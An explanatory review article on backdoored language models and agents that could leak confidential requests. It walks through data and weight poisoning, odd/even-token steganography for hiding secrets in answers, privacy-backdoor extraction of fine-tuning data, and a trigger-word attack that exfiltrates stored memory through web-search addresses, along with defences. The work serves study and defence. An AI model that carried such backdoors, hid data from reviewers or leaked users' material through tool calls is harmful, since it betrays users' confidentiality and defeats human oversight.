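# Hidden backdoors in AI models that could leak users' confidential requests

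## What a backdoored model is, and what it would need to leak a request

A backdoor in an AI model, which security researchers also call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition an attacker chose. A backdoored model passes ordinary tests and serves ordinary users well, but when the condition holds, it produces output its developer never intended. In most published experiments, that output is a wrong label, a harmful answer or insecure code. A backdoored assistant might also pass an outsider some of the contracts, medical histories, source code and business plans that people give it. Whether it could do so depends as much on the software around the model as on the model itself.

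In a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors, Microsoft divides a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that runs them. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, a developer adjusts them on a very large body of text until the model predicts text well. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anyone who has the weights can later fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller dataset, for instance to adapt the model to legal language. Open-weight models are those whose weights the public can download.

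An assistant's weights don't normally change while people use it. For each answer, the software assembles a context from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any attached files, earlier turns of the conversation and any tool results. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that instructions and data reach a language model through the same channel. The operator's instructions and a client's contract are both text in the context, so a backdoor can respond to either.

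Some of the output may be a tool call, which is text that the surrounding software carries out as an action, such as a web search, an email or a shell command. The software adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Engineers call such a system an agent.

A model's weights cannot open a network connection by themselves. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, observes that a model on a local machine cut off from the network has no means of its own to "phone home", even if its weights encode malicious behaviour. A request can get out only if the surrounding software carries out an action specified in the model's output, or if an outsider reads what the model wrote.

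### From stop signs to language models

Backdoors in neural networks are older than today's assistants. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) credit Geigel (2013) with the first hidden trojan in a neural network. Four years later, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) launched the field with *BadNets*. They backdoored image classifiers by data poisoning, which means they placed chosen examples in the training data so that the model learned a behaviour its user did not intend.

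Their best-known case is a network that recognises US traffic signs. They added training pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The sticker is the trigger, which activates the backdoor, and the wrong label is the payload, which is what the model does once triggered. With a yellow square as the sticker, the network misread 90.3% of the marked stop signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

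Gu and colleagues illustrate how weights can hold such a rule by describing two networks side by side. One reads signs, the other looks only for the sticker, and a last step overrides the first network whenever the second detects the sticker. An attacker who has to deliver a network of the customer's own design cannot add a second one, but training on the poisoned pictures produces weights with which the single network does both jobs. In the backdoored sign reader, the researchers found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was in view. The customer in their scenario accepts the network if its accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. That test set contains no stickers, so the backdoor barely affects the measured accuracy.

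Matsuoka writes down the same structure for language-model systems. In simplified notation, let c stand for the whole situation in which the system produces its output (the user's input, retrieved documents, stored memory, the state of the software), let a be an answer or an action, and let T(c) equal 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. Then

p(a | c) = p_mal(a | c) when T(c) = 1, and p(a | c) = p_benign(a | c) when T(c) = 0.

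The attacker wants the payload to work when T is 1, wants ordinary quality when T is 0, and wants few accidental activations.

Users often fine-tune the models they download, and the extra training might overwrite a backdoor. The traffic-sign backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which the network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tried to make a backdoor survive fine-tuning in BERT, an early language model from Google. During poisoning, they added a penalty whenever the changes that strengthened the backdoor conflicted with the changes that later fine-tuning would probably make. After fine-tuning on a standard set of film reviews, the trigger made the model label every negative review they tested as positive, and accuracy on clean text stayed within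 a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's 92.9%. Simple poisoning did as well in most of their film-review tests, but its success rate fell to 14.5% in one where the attacker had to prepare the backdoor on a different collection of reviews, compared with 99.8% for the new method.

All of these payloads are labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the backdoors that came later. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019, but the programme could not take up large language models until Meta released the weights of LLaMA in 2023. By then researchers had started to build backdoors that switched off a model's safety training or made it write vulnerable code. In an agent, the payload can be an action, which can transmit data.

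In the stop-sign attack, the attacker supplies the trigger by putting up the sticker. A spy intercepting a confidential request doesn't write it, so the trigger has to be something the victim's own material will contain anyway, such as a topic, a company's name or a date. Krčo and colleagues used one person's natural voice as the trigger in speech models. In a mid-sized version of OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper, the payload appeared on 90.2% of unseen recordings of the target speaker and on 1.7% of clips of other people. The attack needed two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech. The payload was a fixed phrase in place of the transcript, so nothing leaked, and further training on clean data removed the backdoor. But the attacker touched nothing after the model left training, and a would-be eavesdropper is normally in the same position.

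### The conditions for a leak

Matsuoka reduces exfiltration, the movement of data out of a system to someone not entitled to it, to five things that must all hold at once: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a permitted way out, and an adversary able to receive and decode the result. Take away any one and nothing gets through. An attacker who wants to intercept requests over weeks or months also has work to do beforehand, in planting the backdoor, and needs to stay undiscovered afterwards. The whole chain then looks like this:

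1. The backdoor gets into the weights that the victim runs, and survives any training that follows.
2. The victim uses the model on confidential requests.
3. The backdoor picks out what matters. If it fires on everything, somebody will see it; if it waits for a very rare phrase, it may never fire at all.
4. A channel carries the material out, either through a tool call or in the text of an answer.
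5. The attacker can read what comes out, which means controlling the place where it arrives or seeing the answer, and knowing how to decode it.
6. Nobody notices, or at least nobody notices in time.

A leak requires every condition to hold, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable condition. Multiplying rough estimates for the six conditions would be a mistake because they are not independent. For example, the person who plants the backdoor usually also chooses the trigger and the receiving address. Matsuoka likewise declines to multiply the factors behind an agent's potential for harm, because the available studies use incompatible scales and settings. Matsuoka adds that separate experiments, each demonstrating one link, make the chain credible but are not an observation of the whole chain at work.

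### A law firm with a downloaded model

Suppose a law firm downloads an open-weight model, installs it on a server in its office, and uses it to summarise client files and draft letters. The model has no tools and the server has no outside connection.

The first three conditions are easy to accept. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents, assumes a victim who chooses weights by their benchmark scores and neither inspects them nor tests them with hostile inputs. A law firm without a security team would probably do the same. Its files are confidential, and the vocabulary of a merger or a patent dispute could trigger a backdoor.

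Then the chain runs into trouble. Whatever the model writes appears on a screen inside the firm, in front of a lawyer who is entitled to see it. Nor can a later user coax it back out of the model, because answering a request does not alter the weights, and the context is gone unless the software saves it. (Software that shares one memory among many users is a different matter, since facts from one person's session can turn up in another's.)

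The remaining route is text that the firm itself sends out. A letter drafted with the model could carry a hidden message in its choice of words, a technique called steganography. The attacker would have to receive the letter, know that it held a message and be able to decode it. Opposing counsel might conceivably do this, but an anonymous publisher of weights almost never could. Matsuoka similarly judges that self-run chat models can place secrets in their output but normally cannot send them to an outside destination on their own. However, if the lawyers' own computers are online and the chat window automatically loads images from web addresses, an address in an answer is enough to send data to whoever runs the site.

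Now the firm gives the model web access to look up case law, and a memory that keeps facts about each client between sessions. Every search query and web address the model produces is sent outside the firm. If a query contains the client's name and the lowest price the client will accept, the operator of the receiving server has both. The attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) relies on this combination of stored user information and unrestricted outbound requests, which the paper describes as common in software for running downloaded models. The requests look like research, and the attacker doesn't need to know that this firm exists, because one backdoor can direct every installation to the same server.

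The firm can still stop the leak at two points. First, it can allow connections only to approved addresses, such as two legal databases. Queries might still contain secrets, but the attacker could read them only by controlling or monitoring one of those databases. Second, the firm can record and review the model's tool calls, as some victims do in *SilentCall*'s threat model. Review is harder because a lawyer's legitimate searches also concern the client's secrets, and the reviewer has to distinguish them from queries that smuggle information out. NIST recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that attacker-controlled output can do less damage. In this example, that means deciding what information may leave the firm before the model goes online.

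### Who would need a backdoor

A hosted assistant sends each request to a company's servers, where the company can read or store it. Matsuoka notes that the company doesn't need a sophisticated neural backdoor to retain what users submit. Whether it retains requests depends on policy, contract and law, and can't be determined by inspecting the weights. Users who run the model on private hardware don't expose their requests to a host, but they have to trust weights that somebody else trained and monitor what the tools do themselves. Hosted services can be better placed to control the tools, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* concedes that closed services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed to its attack. A cloud company may also run weights that another party published, in which case the cloud company, not the publisher, sees the requests.

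Three other threats can leak the same data without a backdoor in the weights. In prompt injection, the model receives the attacker's instructions at the time of use, in a web page or document it processes. In server logging, the host's ordinary software keeps a copy of the request. The third threat is malicious code in a model file, or in something packaged with it, which runs as conventional malware when someone loads the model. Microsoft names malware scanners and standard software security as the first defence against this code.

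A backdoor is mainly useful to someone who can influence the weights but cannot see the traffic. The attacker with the least control is the data poisoner, who can alter only some of the text a developer trains on. Poisoners have many opportunities because developers collect so much text. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (individual weights) may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training data. One method is to buy lapsed web domains that a published dataset still lists and put new content on them. In principle, a poisoner can reach the models behind the large hosted assistants, which few outsiders can alter in any other way. But the poisoner neither runs the training nor sees the model before release, and so has to guess which tools the finished assistant will have. A payload that depends on a tool call will fail if the guess is wrong.

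An insider at the developer already has legitimate access to data, training code or weights. Reese and colleagues mention a press report that an intern at ByteDance sabotaged a model's training, though most of the insider cases they list concern stolen trade secrets. They also describe Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a hosting design that keeps refreshing its servers and gives each employee only the access their job requires. Measures like these make it harder to tamper with a model. They also make it harder to read requests directly, which makes a backdoor more useful to an insider who can still alter the weights.

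An intruder with write access to a model's stored weights can replace them, which may put a backdoor into every later deployment. Read access alone is not enough, because copying the weights reveals none of the users' requests. Reese and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to private models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for weights, through weak separation between customers. Wiz also found comparable flaws in SAP's AI service. Both were research exercises, and Wiz disclosed the SAP flaws so that SAP could fix them.

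The publisher of weights has the most freedom. *SilentCall* assumes that whoever trains and uploads the model controls the training data, the training procedure and any reward, but not the victim's prompts, software or monitoring. The publisher need not be the original developer, because anyone can fine-tune an existing open-weight model and upload the result. Kurita and colleagues suggested that an attacker could attract users by posing as a mirror of a well-known set of weights or by offering a version specialised for some field. A model advertised for legal work, for example, would attract users whose requests an attacker would want to read.

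## Experiments in which the model's own answers carry the secret

A backdoor that leaks a secret through the model's answers works only if the attacker can read those answers. Whether the model has to hide the secret within an answer depends on who else reads that answer before the attacker does.

### Who can read an answer

The attacker may be another user. Suppose a company builds a public customer-service chatbot on a backdoored model. The attacker opens a chat and supplies the trigger, and the model prints its context word for word. Researchers have planted this behaviour through poisoned pre-training data. No employee has to approve the answer before the attacker sees it, so there is little reason to disguise it. The attacker gets the company's system prompt and any internal documents the software placed in the context, but can't get other customers' requests unless those customers share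 a memory or a group conversation with the attacker. Verbatim repetition therefore mainly threatens operators.

An outsider who sees only the letters a firm sends or the reports it publishes needs a subtler method. An employee reads each letter before it goes out and would stop one that named the client's lowest price, so the model has to use steganography, which means hiding the secret in the letter so that the employee doesn't notice it.

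Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) built models for this situation in *TrojanStego*. In their scenario, the attacker uploads a model advertised for email replies or summaries and waits for somebody to use it on internal documents. The attacker then sends the victim an innocent-looking email to get a reply, or reads what the victim publishes. An anonymous publisher would have trouble finding the victims, but Meier and colleagues point out that Hugging Face lets publishers request information from people before they download a model. A firm that provides its contact details this way tells the attacker where to send the email.

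### One bit per token

Every token in a model's vocabulary has a number. Meier and colleagues use odd-numbered tokens to stand for 1 and even-numbered tokens to stand for 0. In the common ASCII standard, the letter "o" is the eight bits 01101111, so eight tokens in the order even, odd, odd, even, odd, odd, odd, odd spell an "o" to anyone who knows the rule.

The scheme works because a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways. If the next bit is 1 and the likeliest token has an even number, the model can use a likely odd-numbered token instead. In symbols, let P(t | c) be the ordinary probability of token t after context c, and let V_b be the group that stands for bit b. The constrained probabilities are

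Q(t | c) = P(t | c) / Σ P(s | c) for t in V_b, and Q(t | c) = 0 for every other token,

where the sum runs over all tokens s in V_b. The model's ordinary preferences still decide between tokens within the group. The text suffers when the required group contains nothing suitable, for example halfway through a name, where only one continuation is correct.

Ordinary software could apply this rule from outside the model, but the attacker doesn't control the victim's software. Meier and colleagues therefore used the rule to produce example answers and fine-tuned models on them until the models followed it without such software. The resulting model has a standard architecture and runs without unusual code. It also has no rare trigger, because it encodes a secret whenever one appears in the expected place in the context.

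The receiver needs only the text and the grouping rule. In an earlier design, each bit determined whether the model used its most probable token or another one, so the receiver had to reconstruct the model's probabilities. Those depend on the full context, which includes the secret, and without the secret, decoding was no better than chance.

### How often the secret arrives

The experiment used two models with about eight billion parameters each, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Ministral 8B. Each secret was a string of four lowercase letters, or 32 bits, in a labelled field before the user's question. Training covered 100 everyday requests. On those requests, with secrets it had not seen in training, the fully fine-tuned Llama encoded all 32 bits correctly 87.4% of the time. On unfamiliar requests, it did so 56.1% of the time.

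The accuracy for single bits is higher, at 99.2% and 97.1%. If every bit failed independently, then at 97.1% accuracy all 32 bits would be correct in about 39% of answers (0.971³²), but the measured rate was 56.1%. For Ministral on unfamiliar requests, the same calculation predicts 7%, and the measured rate was 59.7%. Errors must therefore be concentrated in some answers, which are badly garbled, while many others arrive intact.

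An attacker can recover a secret more reliably from several answers that contain it. When Meier and colleagues combined three such answers by majority vote on each bit, exact recovery for the fully fine-tuned Ministral rose from 78% to 97%. An attacker could collect repeated answers if the secret stays in the system prompt or in a file that the firm attaches to every request, but would get only one attempt at a confidential question that somebody asks once.

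The position of the secret matters more. Changing the label or adding unrelated text before the prompt had little effect. But when the researchers surrounded the secret with a few hundred words from Wikipedia, bit accuracy fell from 96% to 71%. They call this "still a high rate", although random guessing would score 50%. A standard formula from information theory gives a sense of the loss. If errors are independent and a bit arrives correctly with probability p, each token carries

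1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of usable information. That is about 0.76 bits at 96% accuracy and 0.13 at 71%, roughly a sixth as much. If the errors bunch here too, some answers would do better than this average. Still, a merger agreement is far longer than the Wikipedia text, and no label marks the sentence that matters. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that real secrets could stand anywhere, and think that more varied training could cope with this, but they did not try it.

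In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) repeated the odd-and-even scheme with Ministral and a slightly newer version of Llama. Both teams tried full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights. The percentages below are the share of answers from which the receiver recovers the whole 32-bit secret.

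| Model and training | Meier and colleagues, familiar requests | Meier and colleagues, unfamiliar requests | Westphal and colleagues, requests in the training style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, full | 87.4% | 56.1% | 41% |
| Llama 8B, LoRA | 89.9% | 26.7% | 17% |
| Ministral 8B, full | 78.0% | 59.7% | 63% |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA | 65.9% | 15.2% | 24% |

The later results are much closer to the earlier results for unfamiliar requests than to the 87% in the *TrojanStego* abstract. An attacker who cannot predict the victim's wording would probably get figures like those in the last two columns.

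Changing the type of task can reduce recovery even more. When Westphal and colleagues asked models trained on everyday instructions to summarise encyclopaedia passages, exact recovery of the secret was between 0% and 5% with the original scheme. LoRA models trained on summaries kept most of their ability to carry the secret when given general instructions, while fully fine-tuned models nearly lost it. A publisher whose model leaks in only one type of task has a strong reason to advertise it for that task.

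A 70-billion-parameter Llama delivered 9% of secrets intact under the original scheme. It had far less training data than the smaller models, so the result doesn't show whether size helps.

### What the encoding costs

A model that must keep choosing from half its vocabulary gets worse at other tasks. In *TrojanStego*, the fully fine-tuned Llama lost about 11% on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, and nothing on two others. The largest losses were on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as limits on format or length. IFEval scores fell by up to 19.4% for Llama and 55.3% for Ministral. The victim in *SilentCall* chooses weights by their benchmark scores, and so would have passed over these models.

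Westphal and colleagues found larger losses on a different set of four benchmarks. Under the original scheme, the average score dropped by 18 to 20 percentage points in three of the four set-ups and by 32 points for the fully fine-tuned Ministral. When they mixed ordinary instruction examples into the training, the losses shrank to between 5 and 7 points in the first three set-ups and 25 in the fourth, and the models delivered secrets at least as often as before. A drop of five points is easy to miss in a model advertised for a narrow speciality that nobody else has tested it on, so poor benchmark scores are not a dependable safeguard.

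Further training is a more serious obstacle. After about 1,500 harmless examples, the bit accuracy of Meier and colleagues' models fell from 96% to 65%, and no secret was recovered in full. After 7,000 examples, accuracy was no better than guessing. A firm that trains such a model to write letters in its own style would probably destroy the channel without learning that it existed.

Editing can also break the message, because the receiver depends on the exact tokens. A replaced token gives the wrong bit half the time, and an inserted word shifts every token after it. A lawyer who corrects one phrase near the end of a letter leaves a secret in the first 32 tokens intact, but thorough paraphrasing would remove it. The model can also repeat the secret later in the answer. Llama still got about 96% of bits right between the 65th and 96th tokens, so an untouched paragraph further down could be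 enough to recover the secret.

### Whether a reader would notice

In the *TrojanStego* study's own test, readers who had been warned could usually spot the backdoored model's answers, although the abstract states that the models "can evade human detection". Three annotators judged the answers in each condition, and the researchers took the majority verdict. When annotators saw single answers, half of them from backdoored models, the majority was right 80% of the time for Ministral and 79% for Llama. When they saw a normal and a backdoored answer to the same request side by side, the majority picked the backdoored one 86% of the time for Ministral and 91% for Llama. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both conditions.

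The annotators were staff at one author's university department and were told to look for unusual words and unnatural phrasing. They reported occasional misspellings and odd capital letters, flaws one would expect when the right token belongs to the wrong group. Meier and colleagues rightly point out that a real reader would have no such warning, but they did not test unwarned readers, so the experiment does not measure how many people would miss the message in ordinary use.

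Detection depends a lot on whether someone looks at one answer or many. A busy lawyer who sees a strange capital letter will correct it and move on, but a reviewer who is suspicious of the model can generate as many answers as needed. At 80% accuracy per answer, a majority verdict over eleven answers would be right about 99% of the time if the mistakes were independent. They won't be fully independent, but even a modest review should do much better than 80%.

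Such a reviewer could also decode the message. Westphal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on outputs from the odd-and-even scheme, and these recovered the grouping and the secret perfectly. The researchers then built versions that depend on a secret key, which made the message harder to read without the key. In most set-ups, the intended receiver also recovered the exact secret more often, for example 43% of the time instead of 24% for Ministral with LoRA. Defenders therefore can't rely on being able to decode such messages. Cryptographers have gone further and designed steganography that is provably secure under certain assumptions about the sender and the text.

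### How much fits into an answer

At one bit per token and eight bits per ASCII character, four letters need 32 tokens and a confidential request of 1,000 characters needs 8,000. Answers from the fully fine-tuned Llama in *TrojanStego* averaged about 147 tokens, so the request would take 55 answers even if every token carried its bit correctly. It would take 115 answers from the fully fine-tuned Ministral, which averaged 70 tokens per answer.

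The 55 answers would also have to carry different parts of the request. This is conceivable within one conversation, because earlier answers remain in the context, but the model has no record of what it sent in other sessions.

The models were also less reliable with longer secrets, and none of these experiments came near 8,000 bits. In the tests with different lengths, models encoded secrets of 8 to 32 bits almost perfectly but got only 80% to 89% of the bits right in secrets of 40 to 64 bits. Meier and colleagues had trained these models only on 32-bit secrets and expect that training on mixed lengths would help.

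Wrong bits matter less in prose than in a password. If errors were independent, 99.2% bit accuracy would leave about 6% of ASCII characters wrong, and a person could still read the text. At 97.1%, about 21% of characters would be wrong, and the text would be hard to read. At 71%, the accuracy measured with surrounding text, about 94% would be wrong.

An attacker could shorten the message by using a code for only lowercase letters and spaces, which needs five bits per character instead of eight. Stronger compression exploits the predictability of language, and if it reached one bit per character, the request would fit into 1,000 tokens. The model would have to do this compression internally while writing a sensible letter. *TrojanStego* used plain ASCII and mentions tighter codes only as a possibility.

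Leaking only a few selected facts reduces the amount of data far more. Suppose the attacker wants to know which of 4,000 listed companies a client plans to buy, at what price on a scale of 1,000 steps, and on which day of the coming year. The company takes 12 bits, the price 10 and the day 9.

| Material to leak | Bits, and tokens at one bit each | Answers of 147 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company, price and date from fixed lists | 31 | 1 |
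| Four-letter key in ASCII | 32 | 1 |
| 1,000 characters at one bit per character | 1,000 | 7 |
| 1,000 characters at five bits per character | 5,000 | 35 |
| 1,000 characters in ASCII | 8,000 | 55 |

The three facts could be worth more than the rest of the file. But to send them, the model would have to find them in unlabelled text, convert them into the agreed code and write a normal letter around them. The attacker would also have to know before release which facts would matter. None of the experiments tested this combination. Both studies used arbitrary strings that were ready to encode, so they show that a model can be trained to carry a short message in its answers, but not whether it can be trained to choose one.

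Each token could in principle carry more bits. With n groups of tokens, each token carries log₂ n bits, so four groups would halve all the lengths in the table. The model could then choose from only a quarter of its vocabulary at each step, and Meier and colleagues expect accuracy to fall. Westphal and colleagues argue from a lower bound that even ten bits per token need not shift a model's output more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Their numerical example assumes that the model's second most likely token is always in the required group. Ten bits require 1,024 groups, so this would be true for only about one token in a thousand, and the example is weak evidence of what an actual model could send.

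The text must also be at least as unpredictable as the message hidden in it, because the receiver works out the message from the text alone. If the model would normally have only two or three bits' worth of reasonable choice per token, it cannot hide ten bits in each token and keep writing normally. Formulaic letters therefore leave less room for a hidden message than free prose.

### Requests stored in a later model's weights

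Answering a request doesn't change a model's weights, but later fine-tuning the model on that request does. Suppose the law firm saves a year of its lawyers' questions with the answers they approved, fine-tunes the downloaded model on them, and then offers the improved model to clients through a chat window. No letter contains any trace of the requests, but some of their content is now in the weights of a model that outsiders can question. If the original publisher prepared the model to reveal that content, the leak happens long after the lawyers typed their requests.

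Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that a publisher can prepare weights to store the victim's training examples. They alter the model before release by adding what they call data traps. In its simplest form, a trap is one unit of the network that computes

h = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is the input, and w and b are weights the attacker has set so that only a small fraction of inputs makes h positive. Training then adjusts the weights according to their gradients, which measure how the model's error L responds to each of them. For this unit, the gradients are

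∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) x and ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂h.

Dividing the first by the second gives x, so the change to the weights contains a scaled copy of the training example that caused it. To keep later examples from blurring the copy, Feng and Tramèr designed the trap so that the step that stores an example usually also switches the unit off for the rest of training. They compare the trap to a latch, the circuit that holds a bit in computer memory.

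The researchers tested the idea on an image classifier and on BERT, and reconstructed dozens of the victims' training examples. They recovered some questions from BERT's training data almost word for word. The traps reduced the models' accuracy, and a trap that failed to close could ruin the fine-tuning, which a victim would presumably notice.

For this attack the publisher mostly needs the fine-tuned weights, so a firm that keeps them on its own server is safe from it. Feng and Tramèr studied classifiers whose owners retrain every weight, not chat assistants. They reconstructed an input from queries alone only for a small image network, assuming the attacker could feed it arbitrary numbers. With query access to larger models, they could determine whether a particular record had been in the training data. A separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024)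 pursues this narrower goal with a simpler attack that also works on text-generating models. The attack can confirm that a firm trained on a document the attacker already has, but it does not reveal a request the attacker doesn't already know.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, went after the requests themselves, with nothing more than the ability to chat with the fine-tuned model. Their attack exploits a common training default. Each example consists of a request x and an answer y, and several popular training programs make the model predict both. Leaving aside averaging over tokens, the quantity they minimise is

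L = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

The first term trains the model to predict the requests, and over several passes through the data the model memorises many of them. The second term trains it to answer. In a chat the model writes only answers, so it rarely reproduces the requests it memorised.

Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to respond to a special instruction by reproducing a request from its training data. The victim's fine-tuning changes which requests the model has memorised, but the model still reproduces them when given the instruction. The publisher gives the instruction to the fine-tuned model and receives the victim's requests, even though nobody knew their content when the publisher added the backdoor. In one example, Zhang and colleagues compared the model's output in response to the instruction with the distribution of requests it had learned. The backdoor reduced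 the divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, from 0.61 to 0.11.

The experiments covered four open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers added the backdoor, then fine-tuned each model as the victim would, on 5,000 examples from either a general instruction set or a financial one. In the practical setting, the attacker knew nothing about the victim's data and used public datasets to guess the first words of requests. The attacker recovered at most 76.3% of the 5,000 requests verbatim in this setting. When the attacker knew all the first words and how many requests began with each, it recovered 94.9% from the largest Qwen model.

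Some of this leakage would happen without a backdoor, because models memorise training data. In one comparison using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same instruction extracted 9.1% of requests from the version without the backdoor and 39.6% from the version with it. Larger models generally leaked more.

These recovery rates required many queries. In the practical setting, the attacker collected 2,000 answers for each first word that seemed genuine, or 100,000 answers for 50 such words. The 94.9% result used 200 answers per training request, or about a million in total. A service that limits or reviews heavy use might notice this, especially because the queries are so similar. The answers also mix real requests with plausible invented ones, but memorised requests tend to appear more often, which helps the attacker identify them.

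The test data were public collections of questions and instructions, not client files, and the attack recovered requests without their answers. Outputs that departed from the real request usually did so near the beginning, and those that started correctly tended to stay correct, which gives some reason to doubt that long documents would be harder to extract. The paper also reports success on mathematics problems, but the figures in that table are identical to those for the finance data, which suggests a copying mistake. A separate run on mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B does show substantial extraction.

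Ordinary fine-tuning, which removed the hidden encoding in *TrojanStego*, strengthens this attack. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of each output that matched a real request, counting from the first token. The average rose from 10.5% after one pass through the victim's data to 62.9% after ten. Fine-tuning with LoRA, compressing the weights to eight bits and additional safety training did not stop the extraction.

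Differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can change the model's weights, did stop the attack. In the mathematics run, the average match fell from 50.9% to about 1%. But the model's accuracy on a mathematics test also fell, from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%, which leaves little reason to fine-tune.

A much simpler change also worked, which was for the victim to leave out the first term of L, so that the model learns to predict answers but not requests. This leaves little for the backdoor to retrieve. The average match dropped from 29.8% to 5.2%, and Zhang and colleagues call extraction infeasible in this case. They report the result in an appendix as evidence of why the attack works, while the main text concludes that none of the defences they tried is satisfactory. They did not measure whether leaving out this term makes the answers worse. Even so, it is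 the obvious setting for a firm that fine-tunes on confidential questions to check first, along with whether anyone outside the firm needs to use the resulting model.

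## Experiments in which the model sends the data out through its tools

A message hidden in an answer carries about one bit per token, and the attacker still has to obtain the answer. A tool call avoids both limits because its arguments can contain the request itself, and the surrounding software sends them to whatever address the model wrote. A confidential request of 1,000 characters takes about 250 tokens in ordinary English, compared with 8,000 in the odd-and-even scheme, so one call can carry all of it.

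A backdoored model needs only one tool that sends data out to leak the current request, because the request is in its context when it writes the tool call. It can leak earlier requests only if the software keeps a record of them, as a memory tool does. An agent with both memory and web access can respond to a harmless question by leaking what the user said weeks earlier.

Each of these tools looks reasonable by itself. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* points out that agent software usually asks for permission once per tool, so a user who approves web search has approved every later search, whatever the address contains. Many interfaces also shorten the addresses they display. Some users check each call at first, but *SilentCall* describes how they start approving calls automatically once the model has been right often enough.

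### Stored details in a search request

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes an attack called Back-Reveal, which uses memory and then web access. When the user's question contains the trigger words, the model calls the memory tool, and the software adds the stored details to the context. The model then sends two requests at once, one for an ordinary web search and one for a page on the attacker's server, with the stored details encoded in the page's address. The attacker's server returns material relevant to the user's question, so the second request also looks useful. After both results come back, the model writes a helpful answer.

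The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They aimed the backdoors at three audiences: people who stream video games or similar content, people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. Each trigger was a set of one to five words that these people already use, such as the name of a drug, and the words could appear anywhere in the question. The users and their details were all invented, and the tool calls ran in a sandbox.

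For each configuration, the researchers asked 1,000 questions that contained the trigger. The models called the memory and then contacted the attacker's server in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases, and more often when the trigger had more words. On 5,000 general questions, one-word triggers caused false activations about 1% of the time, and triggers of two or more words at most 0.3%. Each model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, fell by 0.9%, a drop that someone choosing between models would be unlikely to notice.

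The 0.3% false-activation rate offers the attacker limited reassurance, because the general questions came from a collection that has nothing in particular to do with streaming or dementia. It measures how rarely the backdoor would fire for the wrong audience, not what happens when a carer uses one of the two trigger words, which must be common. The success rate is also incomplete, because a trial counted as a success if the calls appeared in the right order and went to the right server, whether or not the address contained the right details in a form the attacker could decode. The model has to encode the details itself, token by token, and small models may well make mistakes at this.

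The memory tool also returned only a small record, with a name, a location, contact details and sometimes a summary of the conversation. If a law firm's assistant stored summaries of clients' negotiating positions there, the same two calls would presumably send them, but the experiment used only short personal profiles.

Filters that screen retrieved text did not stop the leak, because the data leaves in the outgoing request.

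### Where the figure of 7.8 details comes from

Back-Reveal also aims to make the user reveal more. The attacker's server can choose material that makes the model ask the user follow-up questions, and can include new trigger words to keep the backdoor active on the next turn. According to the paper's calculation, about 7.8 out of 10 personal details would leak this way within five turns if the user answered whatever the model asked. The figure does not come from real conversations.

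The calculation starts from two measured rates. The backdoor activates in 97.0% of triggered questions, and the attacker's material gets past the ranking step and the stricter of two filters in 81.2% of cases. The chance that a turn succeeds is the product,

p = 0.970 × 0.812 ≈ 0.79,

and each successful turn yields up to two new details. If the five turns are independent, the expected total is 2 × 5 × 0.79, or about 7.9, close to the published figure. But the formula printed in the paper is a different one:

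expected details = min(2 × (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵), 10).

Here pᵗ is the chance that every turn up to turn t succeeds, so the first failure ends the attack. The formula gives 5.2 details, and only 6.5 even without the filters, when delivery is 88.6%.

For less cooperative users, the paper multiplies p by c, the chance on each turn that the user cooperates and the trigger stays in the conversation. The table compares the published estimates with the results of both calculations.

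| Chance c that the attack can continue | Published estimate | Independent turns | Printed formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (fully cooperative) | 7.8 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The three lower estimates fit neither method. The paper refers readers to an appendix for the full set of values, but they aren't there. The printed formula seems closer to the attack than the other method does, since the researchers say the backdoor stops working once the server's replies no longer supply trigger words. If that formula is right, a user who goes along with the model half the time loses one or two details rather than most of a profile.

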